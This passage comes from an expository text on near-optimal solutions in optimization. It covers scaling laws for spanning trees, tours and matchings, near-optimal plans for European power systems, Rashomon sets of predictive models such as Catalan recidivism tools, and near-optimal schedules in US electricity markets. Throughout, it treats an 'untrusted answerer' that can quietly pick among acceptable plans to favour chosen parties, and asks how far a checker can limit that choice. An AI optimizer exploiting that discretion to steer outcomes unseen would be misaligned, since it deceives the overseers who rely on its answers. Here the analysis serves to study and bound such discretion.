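Most problems do not split into independent choices. On a delivery round, for instance, changing one leg forces changes to others. Aldous and Percus (2003), in *Scaling and Universality in Continuous Length Combinatorial Optimization*, studied how the excess cost grows in such problems. They let δ be the fraction of a solution's parts, such as the legs of a tour, that do not occur in the optimum. For each δ they looked for the smallest excess cost ε at which a solution can differ from the optimum by at least that much. For large random instances, they expected a power law when δ is small:

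ε ∝ δᵃ

With a larger exponent a, small departures from the optimum worsen the objective less. If the constant of proportionality is 1, changing a tenth of the solution worsens the objective by 1% when a = 2, but by only 0.1% when a = 3.

Aldous and Percus found an exponent of 2 for the minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the given points. Adding an unused link to the tree creates a loop, and removing the longest other link in the loop turns the network back into a tree. This swap lengthens the tree by the difference between the two links. In a large random network of n points, about cβn swaps each add less than a small length β, for some constant c. Making all of them changes a fraction δ = cβ of the tree and adds an average of β/2 per swap, so the added length per point is cβ²/2, or δ²/(2c). This is the same reasoning as for the price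 differences above, with swaps in place of orders.

In *Near-Minimal Spanning Trees*, Aldous, Bordenave and Lelarge later proved that the excess length is of order δ², both for random points in two or more dimensions and for regular grids whose links have independent random lengths. For the upper bound, they divide the space into small patches. A fixed share of these patches contain a loop whose two longest links are almost equal in length, and swapping those two links affects nothing outside the patch. For the lower bound, they prove that the excess length of any other tree is at least the sum of the lengths added by swapping each of its new links into the minimal tree on its own. Few links add very little length when swapped in, so a tree with many new links cannot be very close to the minimum length.

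The 2007 paper proves the same exponent for the problem of choosing items from a long row, where each chosen item adds 1 to the score but choosing two neighbours subtracts a random amount. Dynamic programming can solve this by moving along the row and tracking the best score so far with and without the latest item. Here too, the departures from the optimum that lower the score least are local changes that leave the rest of the row alone. Aldous and colleagues conjecture that the exponent is 2 for many problems of this type. Their simulations of a more complicated model, with 10,000 yes-or-no decisions, are consistent with this.

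### The exponent of 3 for tours and matchings

Aldous and Percus found an exponent of 3 for two other problems. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a set of points, and the matching problem is to pair up the points so that the total length of the links is as small as possible. No simple swap argument is available for either, so they added a fixed penalty to every link in the optimal solution and solved the problem again. The new solution avoids some of the old links, and a higher penalty makes it avoid more.

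For the travelling salesman problem, they did this with an exact solver on random points in two, three and four dimensions, using 100 instances of 512 points for each dimension. The best-fitting exponents were between 2.94 and 3.24. They also studied both problems in a mean-field model, in which the distance between each pair of points is an independent random number. Two points close to a third may then be far from each other, which is impossible on a map. Ignoring geometry let them describe a very large instance by equations on an infinite random tree. They solved the equations numerically and again found an exponent of 3.

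For matching in the mean-field model, the optimal cost per matched pair is π²/6, or about 1.645, and the simulated excess cost is about 2.3δ³ per pair. As a share of the optimum, this is

ε ≈ 1.4δ³

At a tolerance of 1%, about 19% of the points can therefore have different partners than in the optimum. At Gurobi's default tolerance of 0.01%, the formula still gives about 4%.

These percentages may be too low, because the published simulation results are slightly inconsistent. The penalty applies to every link in the old matching but only to the fraction 1 − δ that the new matching keeps. Since the new matching has the lowest objective value once penalties are included, its excess over the old one before penalties can be at most the penalty times δ. For a penalty of 0.06 and δ = 0.19, this limit is 0.011, but the reported excess is 0.017. If the penalties and the values of δ are correct, about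 31% of the points can change partners at a tolerance of 1%. The exponent does not depend on this discrepancy, because δ grows as the square root of the penalty in the results, and that alone implies a cubic law.

Earlier physics calculations for the travelling salesman problem had pointed to an exponent of 2. They compared two typical near-optimal tours, whereas Aldous and Percus looked for the tour that differs most from the optimum among tours of a given length. Aldous and Percus suggest that the different definitions may explain the discrepancy, but leave the question open. The extreme tour is the relevant one for an untrusted answerer, which has no reason to return a typical tour.

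Nobody has proved the exponent of 3, and a similar prediction has turned out to be wrong. Aldous (2005), in *Percolation-like Scaling Exponents for Minimal Paths and Trees*, considered the longest path through mean-field points that keeps its average step below a given limit. When the limit exceeds a critical value by a small amount η, the path can visit a small share of all the points. Numerical solutions suggested that this share grows as η³, and the fit looked good down to shares of about 0.1%. *Percolation of averages in the stochastic mean field model* (2015) proves that the share instead follows a stretched exponential, which falls faster than any power of η as η approaches zero. That result concerns a different question and does not refute the exponent for near-optimal tours, but it shows that a convincing numerical fit over a limited range can be misleading.

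The exponent also does not measure computing time. Matching and the travelling salesman problem both appear to have an exponent of 3, but matching has fast exact methods, while the travelling salesman problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large instance quickly.

### Similar answers and unrelated answers

In all the problems so far, δ shrinks to zero as the tolerance does, a property called asymptotic essential uniqueness. Chatterjee and Ray (2024), in *On the stability of solutions to random optimization problems under small perturbations*, define it in terms of average costs: however large the problem becomes, any solution that differs from the optimum by at least a fixed fraction must have a cost at least a fixed percentage higher. They contrast it with the multiple valley property, where a growing problem has more and more solutions that all differ substantially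 from each other and whose costs all approach the optimum. The name comes from picturing the cost as the height of a landscape, with good solutions at the bottom of separate valleys.

*Disorder chaos and multiple valleys in spin glasses* (Chatterjee, 2009) gives a simple model in which changing the objective leads from one case to the other. Suppose N people must be divided into two teams to maximize a total score. Let sᵢ = 1 if person i joins the red team and sᵢ = −1 if they join the blue team.

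In the first version, each person has a preference gᵢ, drawn from a standard bell curve, and the score is the sum of gᵢsᵢ. A positive gᵢ favours red and a negative one favours blue, so the best plan puts everyone on their preferred team. The cheapest way to change the plan is to move the people who hardly care. For large N, moving a small fraction δ of them reduces the score by about

ε ≈ (π/2) · δ²

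as a share of the maximum. At a tolerance of 1%, the answerer can move about 8% of the people, so every acceptable plan agrees with the optimum on about 92% of them or more.

In the second version, each pair of people has a random number gᵢⱼ, which is added to the score if they are on the same team and subtracted if they are on different teams. The score is the sum of gᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ over all pairs. Ann may work well with Bob, and Bob with Carol, while Ann and Carol work badly together. No division can then satisfy all three pairs, and with many people there are many different compromises. Physicists call this the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model of a spin glass, a type of disordered magnet.

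Swapping the names of the teams never changes the score, but it only relabels the same plan. Chatterjee proves that, with probability approaching 1 as N grows, there is also a growing collection of truly different divisions whose scores all approach the maximum. Any two of them place only about half the people on the same side, as two divisions made by tossing coins would. At any fixed tolerance above zero, an answerer with a large enough problem can therefore choose among plans that have almost nothing in common. It still cannot choose any division it likes, because nearly all divisions score far below the maximum.

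The theorem guarantees very little at practical sizes. It guarantees at least (log N)^(1/8) such divisions, each within a fraction (log N)^(−1/8) of the maximum. To guarantee scores within 1% of the maximum, the natural logarithm of N would have to be at least 10¹⁶, far beyond any real problem. Chatterjee notes that these rates may not be the best possible. Large valleys may well appear in much smaller problems, but the theorem does not prove it.

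The earlier paper *Chaos, concentration, and multiple valleys* (Chatterjee, 2008) links the property to errors in the data. In one example, a path crosses a grid of random numbers, moving only up or to the right, and should collect the largest possible total. A small random change to all the numbers can move the best path almost entirely off its old course. The proved bound on the overlap between the two paths shrinks only as 1/√(log n) for a path of n steps, which Chatterjee considers too slow to matter in practice. Aldous and Percus had already pointed out that such problems have near-optimal paths that share almost nothing with the optimal one, even if the optimum is unique.

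### Essential uniqueness still allows many answers

Essential uniqueness limits how different the acceptable answers can be, but not how many there are. *Free energy of the bipartite random assignment problem* (Shkrob, 2026) gives the growth rate of that number for the problem of assigning n workers to n jobs at independent random costs. Aldous had already established essential uniqueness for this problem.

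The calculation starts from a sum over all assignments, in which an assignment with total cost C contributes e^(−λC), for some positive number λ and suitably scaled costs. For large n, this sum grows like e^(n·p(λ)), and Shkrob derives a formula for p(λ). Every assignment that costs at most c per worker contributes at least e^(−λcn) to the sum. The number of such assignments therefore cannot grow faster than

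e^(n·(p(λ) + λc))

Each value of λ gives such a bound, and Shkrob proves that the lowest one is the true growth rate for any c above the optimal cost per worker. This rate is positive at any fixed tolerance above zero, so the number of acceptable assignments grows exponentially with n, although at a small tolerance they all resemble the optimum. The same is true of the thousand orders.

These are the main cases, with the random instances to which each result applies:

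| Problem | Random instances | Near-optimal answers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum spanning tree | Random points, or a grid with random link lengths | Resemble the optimum, exponent 2 | Proved |
| Choosing items from a row | Independent random costs for neighbours | Resemble the optimum, exponent 2 | Proved |
| Assigning workers to jobs | Independent random costs | Resemble the optimum | Proved, but without an exponent |
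| Travelling salesman | Random points in two or more dimensions | Resemble the optimum, exponent 3 | Conjectured, with support from simulations |
| Path across a grid | Independent random numbers | Many nearly disjoint paths | Proved |
| Two teams, scored by pairs | Independent random numbers | Many nearly unrelated divisions | Proved |

A related result applies when the optimizer fits a statistical model to data. In *Gaussian mixtures and non-parametric likelihoods through the lens of statistical mechanics*, Ghosh, Guntuboyina and colleagues (2026) consider data that come from a mixture of bell curves. They score each fit by its average log-likelihood, a standard measure of how well a model explains the data. If a fit scores within ε of the best possible, then with high probability its squared distance from the true distribution is at most ε plus a term that vanishes as the data accumulate.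 So with enough data, all near-optimal fits are close to the truth and to each other. The proof assumes that the centres of the bell curves lie within a bounded region.

A strict enough checker can limit the choice even in a problem with many unrelated near-optimal solutions, but the tolerance has to shrink as the problem grows. For n random points, Chatterjee and Ray prove that the tours within a relative tolerance of order 1/n fall into groups of similar tours, and that the number of groups does not grow with n. They prove a corresponding result for the teams scored by pairs, although that model has many unrelated solutions within any fixed percentage of the optimum.

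### Why real problems may behave differently

All these theorems assume random data, usually with independent costs, and describe what typically happens as the problem becomes very large. Real costs often come from price lists with round numbers, which makes exact ties more likely. They are also correlated, because a rise in fuel prices affects every route at once.

A few large decisions can matter more than thousands of small ones. In the earlier example, each of 1,000 orders costs $10, or $11 from an alternative supplier. If a wholesaler also offers to fill all of them for $10,050, the answerer can change at most 49 orders at a tolerance of 0.49%, but at 0.5% it can accept the offer and replace every supplier. Someone who studied only tolerances below 0.5% would wrongly conclude that all near-optimal plans resemble the optimum.

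Real constraints can also reduce the choice. A contract may fix most of the orders, or a safety rule may exclude the alternatives that cost almost the same. The answerer's discretion therefore has to be measured in each case at the tolerance in use, as energy planners do with models of national power systems.

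## Near-optimal designs: power systems and predictive models

Energy planners use large optimization models to work out which power plants, storage sites and transmission lines a country should build. Many planners now also measure how much a plan can differ from the cheapest one while its cost stays within a given tolerance. Their method, modeling to generate alternatives, is the same calculation as the biologists' flux variability analysis. They find the lowest cost z*, limit the cost to (1 + ε) · z*, and minimize and maximize a quantity of interest, such as total solar capacity.

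In planning, the idea goes back to the engineer E. Downey Brill, who argued in 1979 that models of public planning problems leave out things people care about. The plan people would prefer may therefore rank below the model's optimum.

Hajikazemi and Steinke (2026), in *G-ORACLE*, applied these steps to a model of Europe's electricity system with one node per country. They found the following smallest and largest capacities among all plans within 5% of the least cost:

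| Technology | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|
| Onshore wind | 236 GW | 535 GW |
| Offshore wind, fixed foundations | 49 GW | 159 GW |
| Offshore wind, floating | 0 GW | 78 GW |
| Solar panels, fixed | 184 GW | 1,290 GW |
| Solar panels that follow the sun | 0 GW | 964 GW |
| Gas power stations | 220 GW | 366 GW |
| Batteries | 0 GWh | 2,336 GWh |
| Hydrogen storage | 0 TWh | 164 TWh |

A gigawatt (GW) is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Each row shows the answerer's discretion over one secondary quantity. One acceptable plan can contain seven times as many fixed solar panels as another, and an acceptable plan can have no batteries. No plan can reach the maximum in every row, because building that much of everything would exceed the cost limit.

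Each row takes two runs of a model with 2.7 million unknowns, and each run is about as hard as finding the cheapest plan.

### A fully renewable power system for Europe

Neumann and Brown (2021), in *The near-optimal feasible space of a renewable power system model*, measured how such ranges grow with the tolerance. Their model divides Europe into 100 nodes and covers a full year in two-hour steps. It optimizes how much wind, solar, storage and transmission capacity to build at each place. The cheapest fully renewable system costs €246 billion a year and gets more than half of its electricity from offshore wind, 24% from onshore wind and 16% from solar panels.

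The smallest tolerance tested, 0.5% or about €1.2 billion a year, already allows onshore wind capacity to vary by about 200 GW in either direction and offshore capacity by about 150 GW. Total wind capacity varies by only about 100 GW either way, because near the optimum one kind of wind power largely replaces the other. Someone who monitored only the total would miss most of the possible variation.

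At higher tolerances, an acceptable plan can leave out whole technologies:

| Tolerance | What a plan can leave out |
|---|---|
| 1% | A third of the solar capacity |
| 4% | All onshore wind |
| 7.5% | All offshore wind |
| 10% | All solar panels |

Even at 10%, a fully renewable system still needs more than 500 GW of wind capacity, about two-thirds as much as in the cheapest plan. A plan can drop either onshore or offshore wind, but not both. It also needs some hydrogen storage and some new transmission capacity, but it can do without batteries.

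The ranges widen fastest at the smallest tolerances, as expected for any linear program from the concavity argument in the previous section. Convexity also means that a plan exists for every total between the minimum and the maximum, but planners may not be able to distribute that total among the regions as they like.

Location is nevertheless one of the main choices the cost limit leaves open. The cheapest plan concentrates generation along the coasts of the North Sea, the Baltic and the Mediterranean, while inland regions produce little. Plans with fewer new transmission lines spread generation much more evenly at limited extra cost. Neumann and Brown also ran the model country by country, with a 95% cut in emissions instead of a complete one. In those runs, any one country could do without any one generation or storage technology and Europe's total cost would stay within 5% of the optimum,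 with neighbouring countries building more to compensate.

The study took 1,968 runs. The most detailed runs averaged 6.5 hours and the country runs 3.5 hours, for a total of about 11 months of computing. The researchers kept this manageable by running many at once.

### What changes when costs are uncertain

All these ranges assume a single set of cost projections. In *Broad ranges of investment configurations for renewable power systems*, Neumann and Brown (2023) repeated the analysis for many possible costs of wind turbines, solar panels, batteries and hydrogen storage in 2050. They ran more than 50,000 optimizations on a coarse and a detailed version of the model, then fitted polynomials to the results to predict the outcome for other cost combinations.

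Planners keep most of their choice when costs vary. At a tolerance of 8%, solar capacity can be anywhere between about 100 and 1,000 GW for at least 90% of the cost combinations. Planners can expand the transmission network by 30% or triple it.

But the list of dispensable technologies changed. In the 2021 study, Europe could give up onshore wind at a tolerance of 4% and offshore wind at 7.5%. In the 2023 study, a tolerance of 4% was probably enough to give up offshore wind, but even at 8% only a few cost combinations allowed a system without onshore wind. The later study assumed that onshore turbines would cost €800 to €1,190 per kilowatt instead of €1,330, with a smaller reduction for offshore turbines. This probably explains part of the reversal, though the two models also differ in other ways. A claim that every near-optimal plan must contain a particular technology is therefore no more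 reliable than the cost data used to reach it.

The yearly cost of the cheapest system also varied with the projections, from €160 billion to €220 billion. A tolerance of 1% is very strict compared with that range. A checker that enforces it confirms that a plan is nearly the cheapest at the assumed prices, which may be far from actual future prices.

### Enclosing the whole set

The minimum and maximum of each quantity define a box that contains all the acceptable plans, but much of the box may be empty. To learn which combinations are possible, researchers must also search in other directions. Most methods choose these directions by rules of thumb. Some use random weights, while Hop-Skip-Jump, one of the oldest methods, penalizes whatever earlier plans used. Researchers typically stop after a fixed number of runs, without knowing what they have missed.

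Turan, Moret and Bardow (2025), in *ORACLE*, solve this problem by enclosing the set between two polytopes, which are shapes with flat sides, like polygons but in any number of dimensions. The inner polytope contains all mixtures of the plans found so far, which convexity guarantees to be acceptable. The outer polytope contains everything that no proved limit has yet excluded. The true set lies between them. Each round of the method works as follows:

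1. Find the point of the outer polytope that is farthest from the inner one. This distance is an upper limit on the error, and the method stops if it is small enough.
2. Run the full model to find the acceptable plan closest to that point, and add this plan to the inner polytope.
3. If the point itself was not acceptable, use the dual prices from the run to derive a new limit that cuts it off the outer polytope.

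The tilted triangle from the first section shows how quickly this can work. At a tolerance of 1%, its acceptable set is the triangle with corners (100, 1), (99, 2) and (99, 100). Minimizing and maximizing x₁ and x₂ gives the box from 99 to 100 in x₁ and from 1 to 100 in x₂. Suppose these runs happen to return all three corners. The inner polytope is then already complete, although this has not yet been proved.

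Measure distances as a share of each quantity's range, and count only the larger of the two. The farthest point of the box is (100, 100). The closest acceptable point is (99.5, 50.5), which is half a range away in both directions, so the error limit is 50%. The dual prices from this run give the inequality

99x₁ + x₂ ≤ 9901

This cut is the tilted edge itself, and it removes (100, 100). The farthest remaining point, (99, 1), differs from the acceptable point (99.01, 1.99) by at most 1% of the range in each coordinate, so a single cut reduces the error limit from 50% to 1%.

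Turan and colleagues tested ORACLE on the capacities of six technologies in a model of Switzerland's energy system in 2050. The error limit fell to 1 GW after 30 rounds and to 0.1 GW after 144. The best of the five earlier methods in the comparison reached only around 4.5 GW within 200 runs.

Part of this difference arises because the earlier methods do not try to prove tight outer limits. Random search had found a region about as large as ORACLE's by volume. But the earlier methods also missed real options. In 200 runs, Hop-Skip-Jump found nothing close to an acceptable plan that combines large amounts of wind, solar and gas power. Someone who relied on its results might have concluded that a country with a lot of wind power has no room for solar and gas.

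ORACLE's weakness is that its search for the farthest point slows as the polytopes gain detail. On the European model with eight technologies, Hajikazemi and Steinke found that this step took about 12% longer each round and exceeded eight hours in round 94. They proved that the farthest point is always a corner of the outer polytope, because the distance to a convex set is a convex function and so reaches its maximum over a polytope at a corner. Their method, G-ORACLE, therefore keeps a list of the corners and measures the distance from each. The list grew to almost 139,000 corners, but the search never took more than 7 seconds in a round. After 247 rounds, the error limit had fallen to 4% of each range.

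That leaves the runs of the energy model as the main use of computing time. Each round needs two runs, with median times of 232 and 159 seconds, so all 247 rounds would take about 27 hours. If each run took 6.5 hours, as in Neumann and Brown's detailed model, doing them all one after another would take more than four months.

An auditor who cares about a single quantity does not need the whole shape, since two runs give that quantity's exact range. The full enclosure is useful when several quantities matter together and nobody knows in advance which combinations will be important. The enclosure depends on convexity, so if a model contains on/off decisions, the inner polytope no longer guarantees anything.

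### Predictive models with almost the same accuracy

Training a predictive model is also an optimization problem. The answerer searches a class of models H for the one with the lowest loss, a number that measures how badly a model's predictions fit known cases. Writing L(h) for the loss of model h and L* for the lowest loss in the class, the Rashomon set is

R(ε) = { h in H : L(h) ≤ (1 + ε) · L* }

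The Rashomon set is the acceptable set from the first section, with models in place of plans. Some researchers set the limit on loss at a fixed margin above the minimum, L* + ε, instead of a percentage. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which several people give credible but incompatible accounts of the same crime. Predictions about individual people are secondary quantities, because a typical loss depends on how many predictions are wrong but not on which people they concern.

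For most types of model, nobody can list the whole set. Small decision trees are an exception. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about a case and ends each path with a prediction, at a point called a leaf. To keep trees simple, researchers usually add a penalty λ for every leaf:

loss = share of wrong predictions + λ × number of leaves

A Rashomon set may still contain more than 10¹² trees, even with only ten yes-or-no features and at most four questions in a row (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025, *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees*). Their algorithm, SORTD, lists the trees from best to worst, so a user can stop after the best million. It combines the best subtree for each answer to a question, and moves on to the next-best subtree on either side only when it needs another tree. SORTD was up to 100 times faster than the previous leading method, TreeFARMS.

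Both methods need yes-or-no features, so users usually reduce a number such as age to a few thresholds. *ArborEnum* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) presented the first method that lists all near-optimal trees and makes efficient use of the order of numerical values. On bicycle-rental data with 279 possible thresholds, it took 23 minutes, compared with 24 hours for SORTD. On the largest datasets the exact version did not finish within 100 hours, though a faster approximation found nearly all the trees wherever the researchers could check it. They also found that using a few coarse thresholds can leave out many good trees, and therefore miss some of the people who receive conflicting predictions. An auditor who simplifies the data first may therefore underestimate how much choice the answerer has.

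Counting trees can also exaggerate that choice. Suppose a bank approves a loan only if the applicant has both a job and savings. A tree can test for the job first or the savings first, and every applicant gets the same decision either way. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (2025) found that a substantial number of the trees in real Rashomon sets are logical duplicates of this kind. As with the kidney exchange plans, it is more useful to measure how many people's outcomes differ.

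### How often equally good models disagree

Prisons in Catalonia have used a statistical tool, RisCanvi, since 2009 to estimate whether inmates will reoffend. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, built alternatives to it from records of about 17,500 releases. They collected 78 simple scoring models with training loss within 1% of the best they had found and similarly even error rates across groups defined by age, sex and nationality. They then tested the models on 1,881 people released in 2019.

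Two models drawn at random from the 78 gave the same prediction for a random person 91% of the time. All 78 models agreed on nearly 70% of the people. For each of the remaining people, roughly 30% of the total (about 560), some models predicted that the person was likely to reoffend and others predicted that the person was unlikely to.

The models could have agreed much less than they did. Two models that make yes-or-no predictions disagree about a person exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. If r out of K models are wrong about someone, r(K − r) pairs of models disagree about that person. The total number of disagreements is largest when the errors are spread as evenly as possible over everyone. Singh and Castillo use this to derive a lower limit on the average agreement. For 78 models that are wrong 35% of the time on average, close to the error rate of their unadjusted models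 on the 2019 releases, the limit is about 54%. Their models made mostly the same mistakes and disagreed mainly about people whose scores were close to the threshold. Singh and Castillo conclude that many equally good models need not make predictions severely arbitrary.

They suggest that their extra requirements may have helped, since every model had to treat groups similarly and lower a person's risk score when that person made progress in rehabilitation. But the 78 models are only a sample. The solver did not finish its searches in the time allowed, and an answerer looking for a model that favours a particular inmate might find one outside the sample.

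Replacing one model with another changes about 9% of the predictions on average, though the two most different models would disagree more often. An answerer could decide all of the 30% of predictions that are contested as it liked only if it could use a different model for each person.

The same contrast appears in forecasting. *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (2026) compared near-optimal models that predict how a quantity will change over time. On most datasets, at almost every point in the forecasts, some pair of models differed by more than half of the best model's average error. On average, a single pair differed by that much at close to half of the points. The exceptions were datasets with only a few good models, all very accurate.

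The measured disagreement between models depends heavily on how researchers generate them. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) tested this on artificial data in which half of the cases had random labels, so a representative set of models should split evenly on them. The researchers trained 10,000 decision trees on the same 8,000 examples, varying only technical settings and random seeds. These trees made similar predictions even on the random cases, so the measured disagreement was far too low. A set of 200 trees, each trained on a different random sample of the examples, came much closer to the expected disagreement.

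### Who does the choosing

Planners and fairness researchers mostly welcome this freedom. Neumann and Brown call the trade-offs near the optimum extremely attractive to policymakers, who can avoid unpopular power lines or wind farms while keeping the system cost-effective. In *Revealing design archetypes and flexibility in e-molecule import pathways*, Kchaou, Contino and Coppitters (2025) studied ways to produce hydrogen in Morocco and ship or pipe it to Belgium. They found that solar power, wind power and storage are not strictly required to stay within 10% of the least cost. If local opposition blocks wind farms, for example, solar power with storage can supply a plant that turns the hydrogen into methanol for transport.

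The exact optimum is sometimes a worse choice than a near-optimal design. Doh Dinga, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) modelled a network that pipes hot water to homes in the Dutch province of South Holland, in *Technology configurations for decarbonizing residential heat supply through district heating*. The cheapest design relies heavily on electric boilers, which cost about a fifth as much as heat pumps but use more electricity. It also places them near the customers, where parts of the electricity grid are already congested. This saves the heat company money, but the grid operator would have to pay for reinforcements. The researchers generated 515 other designs within 10% of the least cost. Some put less strain on the grid because they rely more on heat pumps and heat storage or place the equipment elsewhere. A checker that accepted only the exact optimum would reject these designs, because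 its objective covers only the heat company's costs.

Fairness researchers use the Rashomon set similarly. Arslan and colleagues listed the ten million best trees for several datasets, then searched them for trees that treat two groups more equally. They did not have to include fairness in the loss, because the tolerance left them enough trees to choose from that they could consider it afterwards.

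The analysts in these studies publish the alternatives and leave the decision to someone else, whereas an answerer that returns a single plan makes the decision itself. The calculation that finds the plan with the fewest new power lines can, with only the secondary quantity changed, find the plan that buys the most equipment from a particular manufacturer. An answerer that can solve the original problem can usually complete two more runs, while a checker that relies on certificates may be unable to complete even one.

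For linear programs, the checker can require the answerer to find the smallest and largest values of a given quantity among acceptable plans. Finding each value is itself a linear program, so the result has a certificate that the checker can verify with little computation. The answerer cannot understate the range, because the certificates must prove that no acceptable plan lies outside it. But someone has to name the quantity first, and a model with millions of unknowns has more secondary quantities than anyone could list.

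Another choice is how to handle disagreement between models. Singh and Castillo propose giving each inmate the lowest risk score that any of the 78 models produces, following the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant. Everyone in the contested 30% would then count as unlikely to reoffend, whereas taking the highest score from the same models would count them all as likely to reoffend.

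Compared with the unadjusted models, the lowest-score rule reduced false alarms among people who did not reoffend from 43% to 28%. It also raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17% to 31%, although the tool now in use missed 84%. Accuracy averaged over the two groups barely changed, from 70.0% to 70.6%. A checker that looked only at this average would hardly detect a change that matters a great deal to inmates and potential victims.

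If a supplier delivers only one model, neither the inmates nor the prison staff will know that other models would have judged some people differently. Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that the European Union's AI Act already points toward disclosing such disagreements, because it calls for providers of high-risk systems to supply information about accuracy for specific persons. They recommend that providers train several comparably accurate models and give users a conflict ratio for each person, the share of models that disagree with the majority. Staff could then examine the contested cases themselves.

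The effect of the supplier's choice depends on whether staff follow the predictions. According to *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in college admissions, earlier research had generally not tested whether differences between equally accurate models affect people's decisions.

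## Near-optimal schedules: who gains and loses in electricity markets

In much of the United States, a market operator decides each day which power stations will run the next day. The operator usually owns none of them. Its schedule determines who sells electricity and at what price, so choosing between two almost equally cheap schedules can move money between companies, or from customers to companies.

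### From a schedule to a price

Engineers call the operator's problem unit commitment, because the operator decides which generating units to commit to run. Each generator submits an offer stating its start-up cost, its cost per megawatt-hour (MWh) and its technical limits, such as a minimum output or minimum hours between starting and stopping. The operator looks for the schedule that meets demand in every hour at the lowest total offered cost. The on/off decisions make this a mixed-integer program.

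Operators have only a few hours between receiving offers and publishing the schedule, so they stop the solver at a time limit or once the certified gap is small enough. *Near-Optimal Solutions for Day-Ahead Unit Commitment* (2024), a study of how this affects generators' revenues, gives 0.1% and 0.001% as gaps that often occur in practice. It calls the choice among schedules within the gap random, meaning that nobody controls it.

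The operator calculates the price in a second step. It fixes every on/off decision as scheduled, which leaves a linear program, and takes the dual price of the demand constraint. This is the cost of supplying one more MWh with the units that are already on, and every generator at the same place and hour receives it. If the price does not cover a scheduled generator's offered costs, the operator adds a make-whole payment for the difference. Customers pay for both the electricity and the make-whole payments.

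Total cost is the objective here, and what each generator earns and what customers pay are secondary quantities.

### Five schedules that cost the same

Eldridge, O’Neill and Hobbs (2020), in *Near-Optimal Scheduling in Day-Ahead Markets*, give an example with fifteen generators and a single hour:

| Generators | Possible output of each | Cost per MWh |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cheap units | 0 to 25 MWh | $10 |
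| 5 block units | 0 or 25 MWh, nothing between | $15 |
| 5 costly units | 0 to 25 MWh | $25 |

Demand is just above 225 MWh. The cheapest schedule costs $2,750. It runs all the cheap units and four of the five block units, and gets the tiny remainder from a costly unit. Any four block units will do, so five schedules tie for the optimum.

With the on/off decisions fixed, only a costly unit can supply one more MWh, so the price is $25. Each of the four chosen block units sells 25 MWh at $10 above its cost and earns $250, while the fifth earns nothing. (The tiny extra demand is there to make the price unique. At exactly 225 MWh, one more MWh would cost $25 and one fewer would save only $10, so any price between the two would be valid.)

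A different schedule can also change the price for everyone. If the operator runs all five block units and turns the cheap ones down to 100 MWh in total, the cost rises by 4.5% to $2,875. But a cheap unit can now supply the next MWh, so the price falls to $10. Customers pay $2,250 for energy and $625 in make-whole payments to the block units. The total is $2,875, about half of the $5,625 they paid before. In a market with a thousand generators, one unnecessary unit adds a much smaller percentage to the total cost, so a schedule like this can fall within the tolerance.

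Exact ties may matter less in practice than the example suggests. According to slides from NREL, a US national laboratory for energy research, identical units are common but tend to share a site and an owner. The owner then earns the same whichever one runs. Schrock (2022), in *Optimization Methods for Day Ahead Unit Commitment*, notes that users may break ties by adding small random amounts to the costs. This can make the optimum unique, but chance then decides which unit runs.

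### The New England studies

Johnson, Oren and Svoboda first warned in 1997, in *Equity and Efficiency of Unit Commitment in Competitive Electricity Markets*, that the choice between near-optimal schedules could affect generators' profits. They scheduled 17 units with data from Pacific Gas and Electric, a Californian utility, using Lagrangian relaxation, the standard method at the time. This method finds prices for the shared constraints, schedules each generator separately at those prices and then repairs the combined schedule until it is feasible. Slightly different runs gave schedules of almost equal cost, but the generators' total profits varied by up to 6%, according to a passage quoted in Eldridge and O'Neill's *Revisiting MIP Gaps and Pricing in RTO-scale Unit Commitment* (2018). Such variation had hardly mattered when a single utility owned all the power stations, because it bore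 the total cost and kept the total revenue.

Operators later moved to branch-and-bound solvers, which find cheaper schedules. Switching saved PJM, the operator for a large part of the eastern United States, about $90 million a year in production costs. *Economic Consequences of Alternative Solution Methods for Centralized Unit Commitment* (Sioshansi, O'Neill and Oren, 2008) tested whether the switch also made profits stable, using actual offers from the 276 units available to ISO New England, the operator for that region.

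The first test used a simplified model that ignores transmission limits. The solver found five schedules before the optimal one, which cost $8.07 million. The worst of the five cost $398 (0.005%) more, but in one hour it produced a price of $114.95 per MWh instead of $59.72.

At that price, a unit that ran steadily all day would gain about $2.30 per MWh from this hour alone. But the same paper reports that no unit's surplus (its revenue minus its offered costs) changed by more than $0.02 per MWh, so at least one of the two reported figures is probably wrong.

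The evidence from the full model is stronger. It includes the transmission network, bids from buyers and several kinds of reserve capacity, and it maximizes the value of the electricity to buyers minus the cost of producing it. The solver found 38 schedules before the optimum, which was worth $10,873,267. These are six of them, with gaps calculated from the listed totals because the paper's own "percent" column contains fractions:

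| Schedule | Shortfall | Gap | Average change in surplus per MWh | Largest change per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $130,141 | 1.2% | $0.44 | $3.07 |
| 17 | $13,987 | 0.13% | $0.04 | $0.32 |
| 20 | $6,768 | 0.062% | $0.20 | $5.61 |
| 31 | $306 | 0.0028% | $0.01 | $0.73 |
| 34 | $111 | 0.0010% | $0.26 | $1.08 |
| 38 | $0.09 | 0.0000008% | $0.01 | $0.07 |

The last two columns compare each generator's surplus, including make-whole payments, with what it would earn under the optimal schedule. Schedule 34 is closer to the optimum than schedule 31, but its average change in surplus is 26 times as large. Even schedule 38, which is nine cents short of the optimum, has a price 1.4% too high in one hour.

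A stricter tolerance cannot give the operator more discretion, because it accepts a subset of the same schedules. The range of possible payments can only narrow or stay the same. But the solver may return a schedule whose payments fall anywhere in that range, so a smaller gap does not necessarily bring payments closer to those of the optimal schedule.

### Whether the differences cancel out over a year

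If these gains and losses were random, a generator might lose on one day and win on the next. Sioshansi and Tignor (2012), in *Do Centrally Committed Electricity Markets Provide Useful Price Signals?*, tested this by scheduling the New England system day by day with demand data for 2005. They repeated the year at tolerances of 1%, 0.01%, 0.0001% and zero. These are the annual surpluses of the generator with the largest swing in their list:

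| Tolerance | Annual surplus |
|---|---|
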